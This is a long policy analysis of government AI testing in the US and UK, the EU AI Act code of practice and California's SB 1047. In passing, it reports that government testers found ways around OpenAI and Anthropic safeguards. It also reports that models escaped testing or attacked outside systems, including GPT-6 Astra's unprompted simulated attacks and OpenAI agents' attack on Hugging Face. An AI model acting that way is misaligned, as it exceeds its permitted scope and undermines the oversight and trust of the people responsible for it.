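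OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a weakness in the AI model itself and produced an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the problem within one business day.

This is good evidence that government testers can improve a product, especially since OpenAI admitted that its own engineers had underestimated the flaws. But the testers found the flaws in the released product, after early access had helped them learn how the system worked. They might have missed these flaws under a rule that gave them access only for a few weeks before launch.

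Anthropic published a similar account the same month. Government testers had found a general way around its safeguards that was serious enough for Anthropic to redesign part of the system instead of patching one weakness. Both companies chose which cases to describe, and they would be most likely to pick successful repairs. Neither account shows how often a company decided not to fix a problem that testers had found.

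### How an agreement works

In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with three more companies. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the fullest official description of how the testing works. CAISI can evaluate a model before release, assess it again afterwards, and do other research with the company. The announcement includes no right to test any particular model and no minimum time for a test.

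Developers often give testers a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards. A model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. In an invented example, a model could complete 40 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses 38 of those 40. A tester who sees only the protected version would score it 2. That is a fair measure of what an ordinary customer could get from the model, but the 40 matters more if someone steals the model or finds a way past its refusals. Testers therefore need the version without full safeguards to measure capability, and the protected version to find out how well the safeguards work.

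Officials outside CAISI also see the results. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part in the testing, and they give regular feedback through TRAINS, a task force of national security specialists from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Working with CAISI therefore makes a company known to more officials, including some who have little to do with commercial AI policy.

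NIST's announcement sets no rule on what the centre may publish and gives it no power to stop a release, even if testers find a serious flaw. NIST expects the tests to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

The UK institute was set up on similar terms. In documents from around its launch, it described itself as a secondary check on companies' own tests, not a regulator, and said it did not intend to certify any system as safe.

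### What each side gets

The government sees what a model can do before the public, foreign governments, and criminals can use it. It also learns how to test models, which is difficult without access to the best ones. A ministry that could test only released models would always be a generation behind in its preparations.

The companies receive help that they would struggle to buy. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, believes CAISI's technical and national security expertise complements the company's own testing. Few companies employ many people who know classified details about weapons or foreign hackers, so a government tester may recognize dangerous answers that a company's researchers would miss.

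Government testing also gives a company credibility. The company can tell customers and legislators that government experts have examined its model, and most of them won't ask which tests the experts ran or what they found. This claim is less valuable when more companies can make it, so it was probably more valuable in 2024, when two could, than after May 2026, when more could.

Companies that take part in government testing gain a say in how it is done, which is the benefit closest to policy access. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has instructed CAISI to serve as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, joint research and developing best practices for commercial AI systems. The people who test a company's model therefore also work with its staff on what good testing involves. If a later law required developers to follow best practices, the companies in these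 discussions would already know them and would have helped to write them.

This is the kind of subsidy that Hall and Deardorff described, but CAISI's staff need it less than legislators do because they work on AI full-time, and some know as much about testing as the companies' researchers. They need the companies mainly for their models, so a company with mediocre research and an excellent model would still have a lot to offer.

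### xAI joins

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. Officials didn't specify which models they had tested or what had changed in the agreements, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare*. OpenAI, however, confirmed that it had supplied GPT-5.5 before the model's public launch.

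Forty evaluations average about two a month, counting from August 2024. The number is hard to interpret because an evaluation could be a few days of standard exercises or several weeks of expert work.

xAI's agreement is the most useful for deciding whether safety research wins this kind of access. In July 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without publishing the results of any safety tests. Less than a year later it had the same kind of agreement as its critics' employers. Officials had either stopped treating a research record as a condition or had never treated it as one.

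The government has good reasons not to make alignment research a condition of testing agreements. If it worries about dangerous models, it has more to learn from testing a careless company's model than a careful one's. Refusing to test xAI's models because of the company's habits would have harmed the public. A testing agreement is also weak evidence of a company's character, since the government has reason to sign one with any company whose models are powerful enough.

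Research may still have affected what happened after companies signed agreements. Officials may give more weight to advice from a company whose researchers have invented useful tests, and may accept its results with fewer checks. The public record doesn't allow a comparison of how CAISI treats Anthropic and xAI, but it does show that a company could get a formal relationship with the testers because of its models alone.

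Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says the agreements meant that every major American AI laboratory was participating, though its list of five omits Meta. It also notes that CAISI had no permanent legal standing. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to provide it, but none had passed. The agreements therefore depended on the consent of both the companies and the administration.

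### The unpublished White House framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that moved much of the authority over testing away from CAISI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and the country's cybersecurity agency would work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework for access to those models. The commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, got only a consulting role.

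| | CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Framework under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those that a company supplies | Those that the NSA director designates |
| Main subject | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Timing | Before and after release, with no stated minimum | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Who decides what others see | NIST's announcement gives no rule | Officials share classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
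| Power to stop a release | None stated | The order authorises no mandatory licence or permit |

The 30 days end when a company gives the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who may receive it before the public. The government could therefore get the model more than a month before ordinary customers do.

The order also lets companies help choose the trusted partners. A developer can use this to make its model safer by letting a hospital or bank repair its systems before criminals get the same tool. It would also help decide, with the government's approval, which organisations get its best product first. Smaller companies with no covered model don't get this access, which is one of the more valuable kinds on offer.

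*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with a draft from May. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order gives 30, which is most of the reduction they sought.

That suggests industry influence but doesn't prove it. Officials may have had their own reasons to shorten the period, and three months is a long wait in a field where companies release new models every few months. BGR's comparison also doesn't connect the change to anyone's safety research, and an executive could have complained that a 90-day wait would cost the company money whether or not it had an alignment team.

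The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but would not reveal what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went through it with companies on 4 August. Those present included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

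The guest list again suggests that companies don't need safety research to be invited. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and its chief executive had met both Trump and Lutnick the previous week, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic attended within weeks of disclosing break-ins by their models, which may have given officials more reason to invite them.

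The companies' privileged view of the framework was also less useful than it sounds. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the meeting, and that the White House considered it complete by then. The order had called for officials to design the framework with developers, so either the companies contributed without seeing the full text, or officials wrote it largely without them. However, Forlini's sources called the document at the meeting a current draft, so perhaps the companies could still change it.

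Companies that had not been shown the White House framework might have to decide whether to join a testing scheme without having read its terms. Some smaller laboratories objected, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported critics' concern that the government was quietly choosing who would get a head start. The complaint is reasonable, since a developer that knows the threshold can plan a release around it. The size of the advantage depends on the framework's contents, which the White House had still not published on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

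### Whether a voluntary test can stop a release

The government is inviting AI companies to take part in the framework, and they can legally refuse (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Under the order, the section on testing cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows why a company might hesitate to refuse government testing. Forlini reports that the government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. Export controls let the government stop a release without relying on any power in a testing agreement.

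A company that declined a voluntary test would have to consider whether officials might use export controls against it as well. The Next Web argued that the framework was a gate in practice, because its benchmarks and thresholds were secret and companies couldn't publicly challenge them. That is a little overstated, since companies may decline to take part, but the testing does seem less voluntary in practice than in law.

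Over this period, companies' cooperation became weaker evidence that they cared about safety. OpenAI supplied a model in 2024, when the government couldn't easily have demanded one. It also worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, weeks after the export controls on Anthropic. By then, even a company that didn't care about safety would have had a strong reason to cooperate.

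### A centre that stopped publishing

Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put into effect the order that reduced the centre's role, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The *Journal* report relied on unnamed sources and described a dispute inside the administration over who should review the most powerful models.

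In a letter dated 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had become a trusted resource for leading AI developers. He also wanted it to work alongside the NSA. His letter is an example of the goodwill that joint testing can produce, though it went to the testers as much as to the companies.

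The reports that Budd singled out were CAISI's evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. CAISI published them in September 2025 and May 2026, and found serious security weaknesses. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the testers didn't need its permission. They could publish unflattering results without risking access to the next model, and American companies could only benefit from the comparison. If CAISI criticised Chinese models in public and American ones in private, its reports would mislead readers. But it had once published unfavourable results about an American model too, from the joint test of Claude in 2024.

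By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and was struggling. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent director. One director had lasted only days in April, his successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

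Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared the administration could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but even with more money, the centre would be of little use to anyone checking a company's claims if it never published its findings.

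By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A careful company benefits from strong testers, as in the first section's example. A company might also prefer a small technical office it knows well to a regulator or the NSA. The two motives would lead to different requests. A company that wanted a serious check on the industry would ask for a larger budget, and also for the centre to publish unfavourable results and test models without needing permission.

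In September 2026, several companies signed an accord promising the White House that they would police themselves. It did little to fill the gap, because the administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

### Unfavourable findings in Britain

The UK institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, also depends on companies for unreleased models. A company that dislikes one of its reports could decline to supply the next model. This gives the institute some reason to be lenient, though its recent work suggests that it has not been very lenient.

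In September 2026 the UK government reported on pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI had switched off some of the model's protections for the tests. In simulations, Astra attacked systems outside its assignment in 29 percent of runs without being asked to, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. An earlier OpenAI model had done so in 6 percent. No real system was at risk, and customers use a version with the protections on, so the figures don't measure the danger from ordinary use. They are still embarrassing for OpenAI, which had disclosed a real attack by its own agents that summer.

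OpenAI supplied the model, and the institute published a result that competitors and critics could quote against the company. Publishing such a result is far stronger evidence of the institute's independence than either side's statements about how well they work together. OpenAI also deserves credit for providing the less protected version, because the testers might have found much less without it.

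The institute published its findings about three and a half weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so the public learned of the problem only after the launch, as with Claude in 2024. Outsiders also cannot tell what the institute chose to leave out, or which models companies never gave it. A tester could publish one damaging report a year and still withhold others to keep a company's cooperation.

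The American centre and the other institute rely on the consent of many of the same companies, but in September 2026 the American centre was publishing nothing while the other institute was publishing unfavourable results. The need for company consent therefore can't by itself explain the American centre's silence, but the instruction from the White House is enough to explain it. Officials may have given that instruction to protect companies, to protect secrets about cyberattacks, or to win an argument between agencies. Protecting secrets about cyberattacks is the most plausible reason because the order emphasises classified benchmarks, though it would not justify withholding every kind of result.

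The US government also asked in September to test new models before the UK institute does. Clegg had complained in 2024 about companies having to deal with a tester in every country. If companies agree to the US request and keep their launch dates, the British testers may have less time with each model. The companies will have a large say in this, because no UK law requires them to let the institute test their models.

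## Drafting and enforcing the EU code of practice, 2024 to 2026

British and American testers see unreleased models only with the companies' consent. The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand information from the developers of advanced models and fine those that break the rules. The Act came into force in August 2024, after companies had spent years trying to influence it.

### OpenAI's requests in Brussels

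In the weeks after his first Senate hearing, Sam Altman toured world capitals and called for AI regulation. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents from the European Commission, the EU's executive, to show that OpenAI had privately been asking for lighter rules.

The draft Act put demanding requirements, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they worried that general-purpose systems would fall into this category. That September the company sent a seven-page white paper to the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not high-risk by itself.

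OpenAI used its safety work to support the argument. In the white paper, it described its measures against misuse at length, called its approach "industry-leading", and then objected to wording that might classify all its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read this as a request to trust the company to regulate itself. But a Commission source told Perrigo that at the June meeting OpenAI's staff had not explicitly asked for lighter rules in return for their efforts.

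OpenAI got much of what it wanted. It had recommended scrapping an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work, and the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted it. The company had also argued that drafting job descriptions or exam questions shouldn't count as high-risk, and Leufer thought a later exemption largely met its wishes. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction with far more resources, so the white paper may have made little difference.

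Timing explains only some of the contrast with Altman's public position. OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before he asked senators for licences, and before it had released ChatGPT. It told Perrigo that European policymakers had requested its comments and that the Act had since changed substantially. A company could also want licences for the most powerful models and light rules for GPT-3 without contradicting itself. But the same month he testified to the Senate, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

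OpenAI also demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials in March 2023. Its staff explained that they could instruct a model to refuse to share information on making dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that researchers had found ways around such refusals.

### What the code is for

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing the models, reducing their risks, protecting them from theft and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

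These duties are broad. A company has to evaluate its model, for example, but the Act doesn't specify which tests are good enough. The code of practice, which is voluntary, supplies the detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies can show they comply with the Act by signing the code or in some other way.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, treats even this arrangement as a success for lobbyists. It argues that negotiators weakened most of the binding obligations on general-purpose AI in December 2023 and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. The criticism has some merit, but a code is easier to update than a statute, which is useful when the methods for testing models change every few months.

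### Who could speak to the drafters

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, who had testified beside Dario Amodei in 2023, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the experts who led the safety chapter said their experience came from industry, academia and policymaking. AI safety research could evidently earn someone a role in drafting the code without a job at an AI company.

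Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting online on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The experts published a first draft on 14 November, a second in December, and a third in March 2025. When the Commission released the second draft, it reported that the experts had received 354 written submissions on the first.

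In its invitation to participants, the European Commission promised model providers dedicated workshops with the chairs, in addition to the general meetings, because they were the "main addressees" of the code. The workshops were meant to inform each round of drafting. The first took place early enough to influence the first draft, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).

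Other participants found it harder to be heard. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that these participants submitted questions in advance on an online platform where others could vote for them, and that the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings, and one described reacting to speakers with emojis. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. According to a participant from the rights group Article 19, officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

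The Commission had promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops with everyone, but participants told the investigators that they never received them. If so, this is a more serious complaint than that the workshops were held at all. People who must follow a rule usually get to discuss it with its drafters, but other participants need to know what the providers asked for so that they can respond.

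Google, however, complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but attending a meeting of several hundred people gives a participant much less influence than talking directly with the person writing the draft.

The campaigners also objected to the consultancies helping the AI Office run the process. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaigners were taking their complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a Microsoft partner award, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, also in the consortium, had several large technology companies as paying members. Insiders said the contractors organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. The investigation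 identifies no comment that the contractors distorted, although a summary can favour one side. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, thought the ties could be problematic but did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

To get into the provider workshops, a company needed to provide a general-purpose model or at least have a stake in the business, and its record on alignment seems to have been irrelevant. The reported list of invited companies included OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Amazon, Apple, Meta and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Fifteen of the companies, nearly half, were American.

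### The companies' own frameworks

Research had more influence on what the drafters wrote. Several companies had published safety frameworks before drafting began, including Anthropic, which published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, did much to shape the approach. It tests AI models and was encouraging developers to adopt such policies.

Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels laboratories use to handle dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously, would need stronger security and safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

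OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, under which it rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those rated high or lower.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. They promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Meta and xAI were among the 16, as were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The promises were voluntary, and each company would choose its own thresholds.

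The EU code's Safety and Security chapter adopts the same basic idea. Its first commitment is to write and implement a framework, and the later ones cover the framework's contents and what to report to the AI Office.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | EU code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Safety levels with increasingly strict safeguards | Four ratings in each of four areas | The company defines tiers for each risk, including one that its model hasn't reached |
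| When to test | At every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months | At every twofold increase in effective computing power | Before release, and at trigger points the company defines |
| Loss of control | Tests of whether a model can survive and copy itself without human help | "Autonomy" is one of the four areas | One of four risks that every signatory must assess |
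| External assessment | Outside experts contribute to some tests | Independent audits when OpenAI's leaders or safety advisers call for them | A condition of release, with two exceptions |

The resemblance is close enough to suggest that published company practice influenced the chapter, although Bengio and the other experts could have arrived at parts of it themselves. The code lets companies define their own tiers. A company can set its threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities very high and then truthfully report that its model hasn't reached it. The AI Office can challenge the threshold, but only if it understands the tests about as well as the company does.

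The code draws most directly on alignment research in its treatment of loss of control. In their early frameworks, companies mainly considered whether a model could escape human control. The code also has them consider a model's tendencies, such as whether it resists changes to its goals or acts against its users' intentions. A model might be able to copy itself to another computer but never try, while a less capable one might try whenever it had the chance. A test of capabilities alone would rate the first as more dangerous. Tendencies are much harder to measure, partly because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Companies with alignment teams have done much of the work on this problem.

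This kind of influence doesn't require special access, because anyone can read a published framework. But the company that wrote the framework still finds the resulting rule cheaper to follow. Legislators in several US states later based laws on company frameworks too.

The code also makes the frameworks harder to abandon. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy without asking anyone, as it did in February 2026, but a signatory that changes its framework under the code must tell the AI Office. A signatory that withdraws from the code still has to meet its duties under the Act.

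### A weaker duty and a stronger one

The code's second draft required companies to assess systemic risks, such as nuclear threats, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination, but only to consider some additional risks. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters in identical words to make assessing discrimination optional, according to lobbying papers seen by Corporate Europe Observatory. Civil society groups argued against making protections for fundamental rights voluntary. The third draft moved discrimination to the additional risks, making its assessment optional.

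The matching requests are good evidence that the two companies coordinated, or at least used text from the same source. The evidence that the requests caused the change is weaker, because the investigation shows that the companies asked for it and got it, but not why the drafters agreed. The Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and a fairly primitive model can discriminate, so a chair might have moved discrimination for legal reasons alone, without wanting to please Google.

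The final text, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, moved part of the way back toward the second draft. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, but companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they decide what else to assess. This is weaker than the second draft but stronger than a list of purely optional topics. Campaigners who judged the code by its third draft were therefore judging a somewhat different text from the one companies signed.

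The code's rules on external assessment went beyond what companies were already doing. OpenAI's framework let the company decide when to bring in auditors. The code requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model with systemic risk before release, unless the model is sufficiently similar to one already known to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. A company that finds none must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

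A non-profit representative told the investigators that companies had pushed back on external evaluation, though much less than on copyright. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's public register, criticized the second draft more generally for rules it called overly prescriptive and "possibly dangerous". But at least one leading company had publicly supported the principle of external evaluation, since Amodei had asked Congress in 2023 to make outside testing compulsory.

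The exceptions could make this rule much less effective. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and a company that finds none available can go ahead without one. The AI Office could help by publishing how often companies use this exception.

### Dilution and expertise

The investigators concluded that large technology companies had successfully lobbied for a weaker code. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access during the last stage of drafting. Birhane, Angius and colleagues later cited the code as an example of regulatory capture.

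A defender of the process can reply that the drafters needed the companies' technical knowledge. University researchers can study published models, but they seldom know how a company protects an unreleased model or how long testing it takes. A code written without this knowledge might require evaluations that nobody could carry out. This is a good reason to consult the companies on security and testing, and doing so probably made the safety chapter more workable.

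The companies' expertise is a much weaker argument for letting them influence the rules on copyright or discrimination. Authors know what the use of their books is worth to them, and academics and rights groups have studied biased AI systems for years. Yet the companies pushed hardest on copyright. Earlier drafts would have required them to check that data from third parties respected copyright. The third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The companies seem to have got large concessions where compliance would have been expensive. If their influence had come from expertise, one would expect them to have done best on the subjects they knew most about.

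The companies' power to refuse to sign the code probably mattered more than their expertise. An academic with the same knowledge would not have had this leverage. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign, and that officials therefore wanted to concede enough to get them to sign.

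The Commission also had its own reasons to soften the code. A briefing by EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes how EU policy had turned towards competitiveness and simpler rules since the AI Act passed. The US government also pressed the Commission over the code, according to Euronews (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had already promised that the code would create no extra burden. The Commission was already moving in the direction the companies wanted, so it is difficult to say how much of the final result was their work.

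Under Daniel Carpenter's standard for capture, the critics have a fairly strong case that parts of the code moved towards what industry wanted, and a plausible case that industry helped to cause this. They have not shown that the whole code is worse for the public than a feasible alternative, and the compulsory outside testing counts against any claim that the companies simply wrote it. Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to Europe's economic goals than the original, which supports the more limited claim that the code moved towards industry's position. It also complained that the code still risked slowing AI development.

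### Who signed, and what they got

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small European developers, and the safety chapter has little relevance to them because it covers only the most advanced models.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but Outlook Business reports that it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. The company that rivals' researchers had criticised that same month over Grok 4 thus accepted the safety rules and rejected the rest. Its choice suggests that the chapter wasn't especially expensive to sign, or that xAI particularly wanted to be seen signing it.

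Meta did not sign any part of the code. It had argued that the code's requirements went beyond the AI Act, and in a confidential paper it described the second draft as "regulatory overreach". Meta had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, so it presumably didn't object to having one. It may have objected to the rest of the code, or to officials checking what it wrote. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

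The European Commission comes close to offering regulatory goodwill in writing to companies that sign the code. Its *General FAQ* says that signatories will enjoy "increased trust" and that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. The AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they couldn't carry out every commitment immediately after signing.

Companies that don't sign must explain how they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's. They may also receive more requests for information and access to their models. A company that opts out of one chapter loses the benefits for that chapter only, so xAI can rely on the code for safety but must justify its copyright policy separately.

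Signatories also have continuing access to the regulator. They have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. Those discussions will determine much of what the code's broad requirements mean in practice, and rights groups and academics cannot join the taskforce by signing the code.

None of this depends on a company's research record. A developer with no alignment team gets the same treatment if it signs and complies, while Meta cannot earn it by publishing papers. This is a sensible way to offer leniency because the terms are public and the company must do something specific in return. Its weakness is that signing requires almost nothing of a company until someone checks compliance, and signatories may withdraw at any time.

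### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could do little more than encourage companies to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) calls that year a grace period, when the Act's duties applied but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found the AI Office very cooperative during that time.

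On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so the leading companies face much larger maximum fines, such as €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

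The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office about compliance.

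The choice of those 30 companies is some of the clearest evidence that cooperation affects how a regulator treats a company, because a provider that had joined the informal talks apparently avoided this set of requests. But the cooperation was about copyright and transparency, and had no evident connection with alignment research.

Cooperation gave companies less protection on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the full code but were still criticized over that summer's break-ins by their models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for such companies to get their house in order. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. He said the Commission was in close contact with both companies, so they kept their access even as its tone hardened.

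In October Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had asked the two companies for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. It isn't clear whether these requests were the August ones or later ones. krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* reports that the Commission had approached all the large developers, including Google, which would make the requests less of a rebuke to any one company.

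Virkkunen also said that the companies' warnings about their own technology could be part of their marketing, and that a company that considers its system very dangerous shouldn't release it, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Senators had treated Amodei as an adviser when he told them about the danger of biological weapons in 2023, but three years later a company that reported an alarming result could expect a regulator to ask why its product was on sale.

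The companies may have a legal defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts over whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Some lawyers believe it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official interprets it more broadly in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official's example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

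The narrow reading would leave a large gap, since a model can do serious harm before anyone sells it. But the Commission's reading could be hard to defend if a company never offered the model to European customers. Signing the code may weaken the companies' position, because they commit to assessing risks throughout a model's development. They would then find it awkward to argue that the AI Office should not concern itself with what happens before release.

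The AI Office is also becoming less dependent on what companies choose to tell it. If their answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself. It can call on a scientific panel that includes Bengio, and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers. Unlike the US centre, the AI Office has the right to demand access to a model, and its first full evaluation will show whether it can test one well. By early December 2026 it had apparently not announced a fine or recall against any model provider.

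## State laws built on company safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

While the EU was drafting its code, American states began writing laws based on the same company safety frameworks. California's first attempt, SB 1047, failed, but it is the clearest example of a safety-focused company trying to change a bill. Anthropic made its requests in writing, so anyone can compare them with the bill's text before and after the requests.

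Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The computing threshold was ten times the EU's. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. In his office's press release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Wiener presented the bill as writing into law what the largest companies had already promised to do.

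### Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047

In a letter dated 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. The company compared the bill's protocols to its Responsible Scaling Policy and to the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a start-up. It wanted to remove most of the provisions outside what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that developers should have a protocol, publish it and tell the truth about it.

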